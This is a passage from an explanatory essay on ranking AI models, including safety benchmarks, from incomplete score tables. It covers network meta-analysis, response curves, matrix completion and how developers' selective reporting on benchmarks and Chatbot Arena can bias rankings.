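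Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, used a narrower set of questions. They collected 120 evaluations of 16 models from 41 studies, all on national licensing exams. (The abstract counts ten exam systems, but the paper's table lists fourteen.) They compared the models in percentage points, with GPT-4 as the reference:

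| Model | Evaluations | Lead over GPT-4 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 2 | 12.8 | 5.1 to 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 10.7 | 1.9 to 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 6.7 | 3.6 to 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32 | −22.6 | −24.8 to −20.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1 | −39.3 | −55.1 to −23.6 |

The last two rows illustrate the electrical analogy. Studies compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly 21 times, which creates many parallel paths between them and makes the interval narrow. LLaMA-13B appeared in only one study, with two other LLaMA models. A second study compared one of those models with GPT-o1, and a third compared GPT-o1 with GPT-4. The chain from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 therefore has at least three links, and the interval is about seven times as wide.

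The paper's table also shows that 18 of the 41 studies tested only one model. Those studies contribute nothing to a network meta-analysis, because a high score could mean either a good model or easy questions.

The top two models have only two evaluations each, while GPT-4 has 45. Davies and Galla (2021) found in simulations that unequal numbers of trials systematically bias the estimated chances of each rank (*Degree irregularity and rank probability bias in network meta‐analysis*). It would be reasonable to conclude that GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both beat GPT-4 on these exams, but not that GPT-o1 beats DeepSeek-R1.

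Another analysis in the same paper reverses the order of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-o1. It estimates an effect for each model and each exam system, much as the additive fit does for each model and each benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4 by 12.7 points, and GPT-o1 leads GPT-4 by 12.1.

### Whether transitivity held

The question sets are the biggest concern. Kasagga and colleagues found that scores were 7.7 points lower on the Chinese exam than on the American one, after accounting for which models took each. This difference breaks transitivity only if the gaps between models also differ between the exams.

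That could easily have happened with DeepSeek-R1. One of its two evaluations was on the Chinese exam, and the additive analysis effectively credits it with 7.7 points because models usually do worse on that exam. But DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and Chinese questions may not be any harder for its model. If so, the adjustment is too large. Checking this would require testing several Chinese and American models on both exams.

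Wang and colleagues pooled questions from across medicine, and the gaps between models vary by specialty. Bard performed best in orthopaedics, although its SUCRA across all exam questions was only 0.44. They also cite one study in which Bard answered all 120 multiple-choice questions correctly and beat ChatGPT-4, and another in which ChatGPT-4 beat Bard by 83% to 76%. A random-effects analysis can average such results, but the average depends on which specialties researchers happened to study.

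Model versions are a problem too. Wang and colleagues sensibly excluded studies that didn't report which version they tested, but they also excluded studies that used an API. Their results therefore come from consumer apps, which companies can update without changing the name. "ChatGPT-4" in an early study may differ from "ChatGPT-4" in a late one, and they acknowledge that the date of questioning could affect the results.

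The category "people" is probably even less uniform, since the included studies compare models with groups as different as medical students and surgical residents. For exam questions, node-splitting showed significant inconsistency in three comparisons, two of which involved people. Testing many comparisons will produce a few small p-values by chance, but the p-value of 0.004 for Bing chat against people is harder to explain that way.

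Prompts look like less of a problem, at least for the licensing exams. In 40 of the 41 studies, researchers gave the models the questions without worked examples. The exact wording could still differ, and Kasagga and colleagues list prompting among the possible reasons for the large variation their analysis did not explain.

Neither paper tests transitivity well. Kasagga and colleagues report no test of consistency for their network. Wang and colleagues report one, but they treat any p-value above 0.05 as a sign of good consistency, an inference El-Khouly and colleagues warn against. The large gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is still convincing because many studies measured it directly, on exams in several languages. A safety ranking built from public results would have few such direct comparisons, and developers may have withheld some of the results that would have exposed inconsistency.

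## Putting scores on one scale and predicting the missing ones

The additive fit assumes that one model leads another by the same number of points on every benchmark, but real gaps shrink near the ends of the scale. If a test is so easy that most models score above 98%, even a much safer model can lead by only a point or two, and the same happens near 0% on a test that almost every model fails. Response-curve models allow for this by giving each model one number for its ability and each benchmark a curve that turns ability into an expected score.

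### Response curves

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe each curve with two numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit above it should score 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3. Steep slopes suit benchmarks whose questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can usually answer the rest. If every benchmark had the same slope, this formula would be the additive fit in log-odds.

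A computer fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared errors over the filled cells plus a small penalty on large values. As with Bradley–Terry, the scores don't determine the overall level. Here they don't determine the size of the units either, since doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves every prediction the same. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

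The ten published scores in the running example are just enough to fit this model. Four abilities, four difficulties and four slopes make twelve numbers, and fixing the scale removes two. Without a penalty, the fit reproduces all ten scores exactly and predicts the rest:

| Missing score | Predicted | True |
|---|---|---|
| A on benchmark 1 | 95.3 | 96 |
| C on benchmark 3 | 72.5 | 72 |
| C on benchmark 4 | 62.7 | 62 |
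| D on benchmark 2 | 78.5 | 78 |
| D on benchmark 3 | 69.7 | 68 |
| D on benchmark 4 | 60.2 | 58 |

The estimated averages put the models in the right order, with 83.8 for A, 80 for B, 76.3 for C and 73.1 for D. The additive fit did slightly better only because the gaps in this example are constant. But this fit uses ten free numbers for ten scores, so no scores are left over to check it. If C had scored 84 on benchmark 2 instead of 82, D's estimated average would rise by almost 2.5 points, even though D was never tested on it.

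Ho and colleagues reduce this problem by dropping every model scored on three or fewer benchmarks, which would leave only B in the example. They kept 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. These scores fill about 19% of the table and provide roughly five scores for each number the method estimates. Some come from tests that the research group Epoch AI ran with consistent settings, and the others come from outside sources. Epoch AI also uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on continuously updated data and reports results on a rescaled range.

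The estimated abilities look sensible, with GPT-5 at 2.65, GPT-4 at 1.60 and Claude 2.0 at 1.40. They also track an outside measure, the length of task that a model can complete, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Individual benchmarks with enough data had a median R² of 0.62 against the same measure. Ho and colleagues also compared predicted and actual benchmark scores and found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. This is a weaker check because they had already used those scores in the fit.

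Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A single ability score can't represent this kind of specialisation, so it would also be a poor description of a model that refuses harmful requests reliably but is easy to hijack.

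The curves are also hard to estimate near their flat ends. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. A safety test that nearly every model passes has the same problem at the other end of the curve. Ten of 11 models tied at zero successful attacks on InjecAgent, so a fitted curve could show that the test was easy for these models, but not how easy, and it would provide little information about which model was safest.

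### Controlling the influence of similar benchmarks

Response curves adjust for difficulty, but like a plain average, they give extra weight to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure. Lin and Lin address this in *Balance of Benchmarks*, using 5,371 scores that developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks.

They fit curves much like Epoch AI's, then give less weight to benchmarks that resemble many others. A language model turns each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, and the distance d between two lists measures how different the descriptions are. A benchmark's weight is

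1 / Σ e^(−d²/(2h²))

The sum covers every benchmark, including the one being weighted, and h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. A benchmark unlike any other has a sum of 1 and keeps its full weight. If someone lists a benchmark five times, each listing has a sum of 5 and gets a weight of 1/5, so the five together count as one benchmark.

To test the weighting, Lin and Lin added four exact copies of a benchmark's scores, repeating this separately for eight benchmarks, and measured how far the models moved in the ranking. A copy contains no new information, so ideally no model would move. Models moved an average of 5.91 places with standardised averages, 1.95 with equally weighted response curves, and 0.63 with the new weights, though one model still moved 44 places with the new weights.

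Giving each benchmark a fixed weight works poorly when developers report different benchmarks. Suppose P's developer reports all five copies of a test and Q's developer reports only the original. Each copy has a weight of 1/5, so the test counts fully for P but only one-fifth as much for Q. Q's estimated ability then depends too heavily on its other results. When only 25% of the models with the original score also had the copies, the fixed weights did worse than equal weights, moving models by 0.76 places instead of 0.68.

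Real tables often have this little overlap. Lin and Lin paired each benchmark with the one whose description was most similar, and in 66 of the 148 cases at most a quarter of the models with a score on one also had a score on the other.

They fix this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks that model reports. Q's single listing then gets a weight of 1 and P's five listings get 1/5 each, so the test counts once for each model. With 25% overlap, this reduced the average movement to 0.15 places. It beat equal weighting in all 88 scenarios they tried with response curves.

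Lin and Lin also tested whether more benchmarks improve predictions. They hid whole families of related benchmarks and measured how well a ranking based on the others matched the hidden results. Moving from a selected suite of ten benchmarks to the full collection raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839 for models with at least three scores in the suite, and from 0.765 to 0.802 for a broader group.

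The new weights explain little of this gain, since equal weights gained about as much (0.037 and 0.034). Some of the gain may also come from inconsistent testing. After Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in settings, the gain on the same targets fell from 0.051 to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The weights are still useful because they stop duplicates from distorting a ranking.

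Similar descriptions may be a poor reason to reduce a safety benchmark's weight. Desai and colleagues found that two tests labelled "refusal" often rank models quite differently, so treating them as near-copies could discard information.

### Filling the table with two factors

In log-odds, the response curve equals αC − αD. The term −αD depends only on the benchmark, and αC is the product of a benchmark number, α, and a model number, C. Low-rank matrix completion extends this by adding a few more such products, called factors, so that models can differ in more than one way.

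Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two factors in their predictor, BenchPress:

prediction = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Each model has its own u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has its own v₁ and v₂. Without the two products, this is the additive model.

The data include only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This leaves 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which cover 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. BenchPress converts percentages to log-odds and puts every benchmark on the same scale. It then alternates between finding the best u's for the current v's and the best v's for the current u's. It does this from ten random starting points, averages the results, and converts the predictions back to ordinary scores.

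The strongest factor in the completed table is general ability, and every benchmark is related to it in the same direction. A second factor separates long-context and coding tests from web-search and competition-maths tests. Using more than two factors made predictions of hidden scores worse.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked at blocks of the table with no gaps, where two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. But the blocks are small, which makes such a high percentage easier to reach. The one with 13 benchmarks has only six models, and five factors would explain all the variation among any six models.

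To measure accuracy, they hid half of each model's scores at random and predicted them from all the other scores. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. On a larger table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

BenchPress's predictions are accurate enough to show roughly where a model stands, but often not to rank it against close rivals. Half of the errors were larger than 4.6 points, and neighbouring models in the running example are only 4 points apart. A 90% prediction interval was typically about 27 points wide. When BenchPress filled in the hidden scores, it put 84% of model pairs in the right order on a typical benchmark, and 92% of pairs that were at least five points apart.

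Some of the paper's other figures understate the prediction error. For 27 newly released models, the median error fell to 2.57 points when BenchPress was given ten of a model's scores. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted those ten scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so nearly half of its errors were counted as zero, and its median error of 0.5 points is roughly the error of its best real prediction. The 4.6-point figure is a better guide because it covers only hidden scores.

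### Why hiding known scores is not enough

When analysts test a prediction method by hiding scores and checking its predictions against them, they can use only published scores, which may differ from the missing ones.

Missing scores are probably harder to predict than published ones, even if nobody has concealed anything. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and popular benchmarks have a disproportionate share of the scores. The usual mathematical guarantees for matrix completion assume that every cell is equally likely to be filled, so they don't apply here. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept this uneven coverage because they want only a rough prediction and because a stricter standard would leave too few scores.

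Predictions are less accurate where coverage is thin. In a separate test, the median error was 5.8 points when BenchPress had only five scores on a benchmark, and 4.7 when it had 20. The 80% prediction intervals narrowed from 32 points to 23. Empty cells are more common in thinly covered rows and columns, so the average error measured on filled cells is likely to understate the error on empty ones. An analyst can partly correct for this by hiding more scores and reporting errors separately for models with few scores and models with many.

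Selective reporting is a harder problem. Suppose a model takes ten equally difficult safety tests, scoring 80 on five and 60 on the others, and its developer publishes only the 80s. An analyst hides each published score in turn, predicts it from the other four, and gets 80 every time, so the measured error is zero. But the analyst will also predict 80 for each unpublished test, which is 20 points too high.

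The check estimates the average error in predicting published scores, but the analyst needs the average error for unpublished ones. Hiding more scores, or repeating the check with different random choices, wouldn't fix this. The two averages can match if scores are missing at random, but that assumption is in doubt.

A better check needs results that developers didn't choose. Before an outsider runs a test that a developer left out, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, an analyst could record a prediction and then compare it with the result. Many such comparisons would show whether predictions are systematically too high for scores that developers didn't report. The check would still be imperfect because outsiders also choose which models and tests to study.

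Another approach is to delete scores from a nearly complete table in a realistic way. Lin and Lin did this with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, using a table with 30 model configurations and 99.6% of its cells filled. When the chance of deleting a score depended on the score itself, their rankings performed worse than with comparable random gaps, and the stronger the dependence, the worse they performed. The new benchmark weights didn't prevent this. Copying the pattern of gaps from the developer-reported table onto BIG-bench also made predictions worse. But they write that the actual reporting process "remains unidentified", so nobody knows which of their simulated patterns is closest to what developers do.

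### Simulations with three kinds of gap

Qu and colleagues simulated all three standard kinds of missing data to test a fast way to fit item response theory, which applies response curves to individual questions rather than whole benchmarks. Each simulation had 1,000 models and 1,000 questions with known abilities and difficulties, and they repeated each setting 50 times.

| Kind of gap | How they deleted answers |
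|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Deleted up to 80% of answers by chance |
| Missing at random | Made deletion more likely for models and questions further down the list |
| Missing not at random | Picked some questions at random and deleted every wrong answer to them |

When data were missing completely at random or missing at random, their method recovered the true ranking about as well as the slower alternatives. It also performed well when wrong answers were missing, while mirt, a standard software package, failed to produce estimates.

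This result offers limited reassurance about safety rankings, because the simulated gaps are much easier to handle than selective reporting. The simulation assigned abilities at random, so a model's position in the list had nothing to do with its ability. In real tables, newer models tend to be more capable and also take different tests.

The simulation also deleted wrong answers in the same way for every model. If all the remaining answers to a question are correct, the fit treats the question as extremely easy, and it provides almost no information about the models. The questions unaffected by deletion still include every model's right and wrong answers, so they can keep the ranking accurate.

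A developer's reporting choices affect only its own models. Suppose X and Y each give safe answers to 50 of 100 equally hard prompts, and X's developer leaves out 25 of X's failures. X then appears safe on 50 of 75 prompts, or 67%, while Y remains at 50%. A response-curve model will rank X above Y even though they performed equally well, and fitting the curves faster will not correct this error.

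A predictor could instead learn from examples of many kinds of gap. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on more than a million artificial tables. In some of them, the chance that an entry was missing depended on its value. With the same testing budget, MatrixFormer predicted language-model benchmark scores better than kernel ridge regression, a standard prediction method, on two collections and worse on two others.

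Such training could correct for selective reporting if the artificial gaps resembled the ones developers create, but whether they do can't be determined from the published scores. Selection models, which explicitly describe how developers decide what to publish, have the same problem.

### Whether safety scores follow the same pattern

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of ability. Of the 133 benchmarks in the BenchPress table, only one is labelled as a safety test, a combined score from the OLMES collection. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that it was the hardest benchmark to match with another. The typical benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match, although some of these correlations are based on as few as five models with scores on both benchmarks. The safety score's closest match was HumanEval, a coding test, with a correlation of 0.62.

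The safety benchmark was also among the five least related to general ability. Predicting its score from HumanEval still gave a median error of only 5.8 points, so the two are somewhat related. But a buyer would be right to distrust a safety score estimated from how well a model writes code. The table has only one safety column, so it can't show how well one safety test predicts another.

The earlier comparisons of safety benchmarks suggest that a score on one test can predict a missing score on another when both reward refusals, but often not when they test different risks. Safety scores may also need more factors than ability scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors in eight safety benchmarks, while BenchPress uses two for 133 benchmarks that mostly measure ability.

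Lin and Lin, and Qu and colleagues, use response curves in which a model with more ability should do at least as well on every test. This doesn't hold for OR-Bench-Hard when the other tests reward refusals, because stricter models tend to do worse on it, so an analyst should fit it separately.

A developer can also change a model's safety without changing its ability much. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study included two models whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed. Such a model would probably keep most of its coding and maths scores, so a predictor that relied on those scores would predict nearly the same safety score for it as for the original model.

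This is another reason to fill gaps only within groups of similar safety tests. Analysts should also hide some known safety scores, predict them, and compare the errors with those from guessing each benchmark's average. If the predictions aren't clearly more accurate than the averages on scores that developers chose to publish, there is no good reason to trust them for unpublished scores, and those cells should stay blank.

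## How selective reporting biases a ranking

A developer can make its model look safer by publishing results only from easy benchmarks. The additive fit corrects for this, as it did for D in the original example, even if the developer chose those benchmarks on purpose.

The fit can't repair a different kind of choice, where a developer runs several tests and publishes only the results that are unusually good for its model. The second version of the example changes only D's scores. D now does much better on benchmark 1 than on the others, and its developer ran all four tests and published only the 94. (The unpublished scores are in parentheses.)

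| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 92 | 86 | 76 | 66 | 80 |
| D, true scores | 94 | (74) | (64) | (56) | 72 |
| D, additive fit | 94 | 88 | 78 | 68 | 82 |

D's true average is still 72, so the correct order remains A, B, C, D. But D beat B by 2 points on benchmark 1, and the fit assumes that D would beat B by 2 points on every benchmark. It therefore estimates D's average at 82, second to A's 84. B and C each drop a place, although nothing about them has changed. Bradley–Terry with a penalty of λ = 1 also gives the order A, D, B, C, because D has two wins and no losses.

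D's published score is 22 points above its true average. Of these, 12 points come from the test being easy, since B also scored 12 points above its own average there. The other 10 are specific to D and could reflect a real strength on that kind of prompt, a lucky run, or training aimed at that test. The fit corrects only for the easy test, so these 10 points remain in D's estimate.

Suppose instead that D would score 94, 88, 78 and 68, but its developer could afford only one test and so also publishes only a 94. Readers see the same ten numbers and six blanks in both cases, but D belongs in last place in one and second place in the other. Any method that uses only the published scores has to give D the same rank in both cases. Statisticians say that D's average is not identified.

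Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to estimate the correlation between how good a result was and whether it was reported, after accounting for what the available data did show. The data were real tables of ability results from Papers with Code. In 8 of 13 attempts the estimate reached its limit of +1 or −1, a typical sign that the data can't determine the correlation. Among the other estimates, one pair of image tests gave +0.87, which would mean that researchers mostly publish good results, while machine translation gave −0.90, which would mean that they mostly publish bad ones.

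### How large the error can be

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 that the error in a published average is always the product of three numbers:

published average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

f is the share of the model's scores that its developer published, and σ is the standard deviation of all its scores, including the unpublished ones. Across tests, ρ is the correlation between a score and whether the developer published it (1 for yes, 0 for no). The formula is exact. For D, f is 1/4, σ is 14.2 and ρ is 0.89, which gives the 22 points above.

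Adjusting for difficulty first turns D's four scores into 82, 68, 68 and 70. The standard deviation falls to 5.8, but the correlation between score and publication rises to 0.99, and the error is 10 points. The adjustment reduces the error by making the scores less spread out, but the developer still publishes the best one.

Even a slight preference for good results can matter when most results are missing. Suppose a developer publishes 10% of its scores, about the fill rate of the table of developer-reported scores that Lin and Lin compiled. With a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of only 0.1, the error is

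0.1 × √(0.9/0.1) × 15 = 0.1 × 3 × 15 = 4.5 points

The published scores are on average only 5 points better than the unpublished ones, but the resulting error of 4.5 points is larger than the gap between neighbouring models in the example. If the developer published 90% of its scores, the same correlation would cause an error of half a point.

The formula doesn't include the number of tests. If there were ten times as many benchmarks, and developers still published a tenth of their results, the intervals would narrow but the error would stay the same.

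Errors in the models' averages affect a ranking only if they differ between models. If every model's average were 4.5 points too high, the order would still be right. The order can be wrong when some developers are more selective than others, or publish a smaller share of their results. Nobody can tell how selective a developer was from the published scores alone, because ρ also depends on the unpublished ones.

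### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It measures user preference rather than safety, but developers have similar incentives. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

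*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names. A developer could see every score, release one version, and leave the other scores unpublished. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic labs. Some of the counts may be wrong, because the researchers identified the developers mainly by asking the anonymous models who had made them. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then took second place with the one model it made public.

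Hidden variants are harder to notice than hidden benchmark results because they leave no blank in the score matrix. Only the released model has a row, and that row can be full.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, since the highest score is usually one that got lucky. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (Their summary of findings instead gives about 100 points for ten variants, so the two figures conflict.)

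In another test on the real site, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each. But a developer can exploit this noise by reporting only the best of many scores. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

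The study also found that the site treated models unequally in other ways. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. The site had also nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, including 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

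Extra votes should make a Bradley–Terry score more precise, not higher, but developers also receive users' prompts, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with responses judged by an AI model. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the training mix, and 49.9% at 70%. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the models had mostly improved at Arena-style prompts.

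Removing models from further testing can also bias a ranking. In one simulation, four models had different strengths on two kinds of task, and the mix of tasks shifted over time. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order because its old results no longer reflected the tasks the others faced.

### The operators' reply and later rules

The site's operators, who now call it Arena, disputed much of this. They wrote that their rules on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for. They estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. They also objected that ArenaHard is not the same as the Arena, and that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap.

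Another objection was that open models make up 40.9% of the site's data, not 8.8%. This seems to be mostly a disagreement about categories. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate figure for open-weight ones, and the two figures total 38.6%.

The estimates of 11 and 50 points are probably less contradictory than they look. If the variants are all equally good, a developer gains only from noise, and 11 points is plausible. If they really differ, the winner is better at attracting votes, and more voting won't remove its lead. The operators approve of this because they think a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a rival that tested only one version can still lose its place to a developer whose models are worse on average, as happened in a simulation by Singh and colleagues.

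A ranking can also mislead if the public doesn't get the model that earned the score. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes a statement by the leaderboard's operators that Meta's listed version of Llama 4 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. In their first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that they had skipped the main point, which is that developers can submit dozens of models and publish only the winner.

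The rules have changed several times since. The site's original policy, from LMSYS (2024), required only that listed models be accessible to outsiders. In May 2025 the site, then called LMArena, stated that all developers may test several variants. If more than ten models were in testing at once, a score would stay "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. The site also promised a public list of retired models. By September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a "preliminary" label applied to any model that had been tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants.

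Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires developers who want a score listed before a model's full release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they aren't.

These rules deal fairly well with lucky scores, because fresh votes correct them, but they don't stop developers from choosing which scores to reveal. The newest policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a developer test several variants, withdraw any of them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time, but the policy does neither.

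### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders usually can't count a developer's private variants. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many there could be before a published lead over a particular rival stops being good evidence that the developer has the better model.

The main example is the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by ability. It led by 2.61 times the standard error. If two models are equally good, a given one has about a 0.45% chance of leading by that much. If the developer tried k variants, the chance that at least one would lead by that much is at most k times as large, however the variants are related. This upper limit stays below 5% for up to 11 variants, so the lead is still decent evidence if the developer tried no more than that.

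This calculation is cautious, because variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores are correlated. If 27 variants gave identical answers, they would be equivalent to one attempt. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen consider, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. The top model's lead would survive 27 variants only if the scores of every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs.

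This correlation is hard to estimate even when the variants are public, and outsiders can't measure it at all when the variants are hidden. For one family of fine-tuned models, it was 0.90 across all the questions but only 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking. That score gave equal weight to two tests, and the one with far fewer questions contributed 91% of the noise. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects on the larger test, rather than single questions, as varying by chance, the correlation rose to 0.92.

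They then checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. In 391, the lead was too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Hidden selection is therefore often a secondary problem on a crowded leaderboard, because ordinary noise already makes most neighbouring ranks unreliable. It matters for the few leads that look solid. Of the three convincing leads, one would stop being convincing if three hidden variants had been tested. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors survived every adjustment in the main audit.

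A developer could train several versions of a model, test them privately on a public safety benchmark, and release the one that refuses the most prompts. Yang and Chen don't claim that the developers on this leaderboard tested variants privately, and its benchmarks measure ability rather than safety.

### Antidepressant trials with a complete record

To measure the effect of selective reporting directly, researchers need the results that weren't published. These are rarely available for AI models, but drug companies submit trial results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) even when they never publish them in a journal.

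Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud (2012), in *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials*, used FDA records of 74 trials that compared 12 antidepressants with a placebo. Journals had published only 51 of them. According to *A test for reporting bias in trial networks*, the other 23 went unpublished because their results were negative. Trinquart and colleagues ran one network meta-analysis on the FDA data and another on the published articles:

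| | FDA records | Published articles |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant differences, out of 66 pairs of drugs | 2 | 9 |
| Differences of moderate size | 3 | 18 |
| Chance that paroxetine is the best drug | 33.9% | 41.0% |
| Chance that mirtazapine is the best drug | 7.3% | 30.2% |

For 30 of the 66 pairs, the published estimate had the wrong sign, was more than twice as large as it should have been, or was off by a similar amount. In 13 pairs, the drug that looked better in the articles was worse in the FDA data. Paroxetine stayed in first place, but mirtazapine rose to tie with it, and two forms of venlafaxine fell from second to third as a result.

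Missing trials were only part of the cause, because some articles also reported a more favourable analysis than the one in the FDA's review. When Trinquart and colleagues separated the two effects, leaving out trials changed 19 of the 66 differences by at least 100%, and changing the analysis changed 21 by at least that much. An AI developer could similarly publish a test result but choose a lenient grader, and the table would then have no blank to indicate selective reporting.

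The researchers also tested what happens if only one drug benefits from selective reporting. They used published results for that drug and FDA data for the other eleven, and repeated this for each drug in turn. When only mirtazapine's results were selectively reported, its chance of being the best rose from 7.3% to 80.6%. In five of the 12 tests, selective reporting moved a lower-ranked drug into first place. Two of these drugs had ranked second, one fourth and two eighth. The top three changed in half of the tests. These tests are probably the closest parallel to a single AI developer hiding its bad results while its competitors publish everything.

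The published data showed little sign of selective reporting. Researchers often look for missing trials by plotting each trial's result against its precision, since a lopsided plot suggests that small trials with unfavourable results are missing. None of the 12 plots looked lopsided. Each drug had also been compared only with a placebo, so the network had no loops in which to test consistency.

Applying these numbers to AI would be a mistake. Around 90% of the cells in a typical table of AI results are missing, compared with 31% of the antidepressant trials, so the bias could be much worse in AI. But many AI results are missing because nobody ran the test. Selective reporting varies even within psychiatry. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* describes it as strong for antidepressants but weak for antipsychotics.

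### Evidence for AI safety rankings

No published study appears to have measured how much selective reporting changes a safety ranking of AI models. A direct test would compare developers' published safety scores with independent scores for the same models, including scores on tests whose results the developers left out.

The available comparisons are much less specific. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues counted conflicting scores from all kinds of benchmarks, including disagreements between two outside evaluators as well as between an outside evaluator and a developer. They counted any gap above 5%, even if random noise could explain it. Of all model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one kind of evaluator, only 7.2% had a gap that large. Even a high rate of disagreement wouldn't show selective reporting, since different test settings can also change a score.

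Developers' own reports contain few independent results to compare with. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the reports, the developer copied some or all of its competitors' scores from other documents. Copying adds a second layer of selection, because it limits the comparison to results that someone chose to publish.

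*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) builds a composite safety score for ten models from developers' documents and independent tests. But 13 of the 70 values behind its indicators are estimates, and the score mixes models' behaviour with how much their developers disclose. The paper sensibly doesn't emphasise the resulting ranking. Because the score combines developers' evidence with independent evidence, it can't show whether developers' scores are more flattering than independent ones.

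The full table that Stanford CRFM produced for HELM Safety may allow a rough test of this bias. An analyst could rank the models using only the results that were already public, then compare that ranking with the one from the full table. However, most of the models had no full public result, so they couldn't be ranked this way. The comparison would also miss any private tests outside HELM Safety's five benchmarks.

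So the evidence for bias in safety rankings is indirect. Developers benefit from looking safe, and Chatbot Arena and the antidepressant trials show that companies with similar incentives have published selectively when they could. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a high rank that rests on one or two first-party scores, but it isn't enough to work out how many points to subtract.

### How publishing more can lower a model's rank

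A ranking that ignores missing results can penalize developers for publishing all their results. If D's developer had published all four scores in the second version of the example, the additive fit would have given D its true average of 72 and ranked it last. Withholding three results raised D's estimated score by 10 points and moved it up two places. B's developer published everything, and B ranked below D even though D is 8 points less safe.

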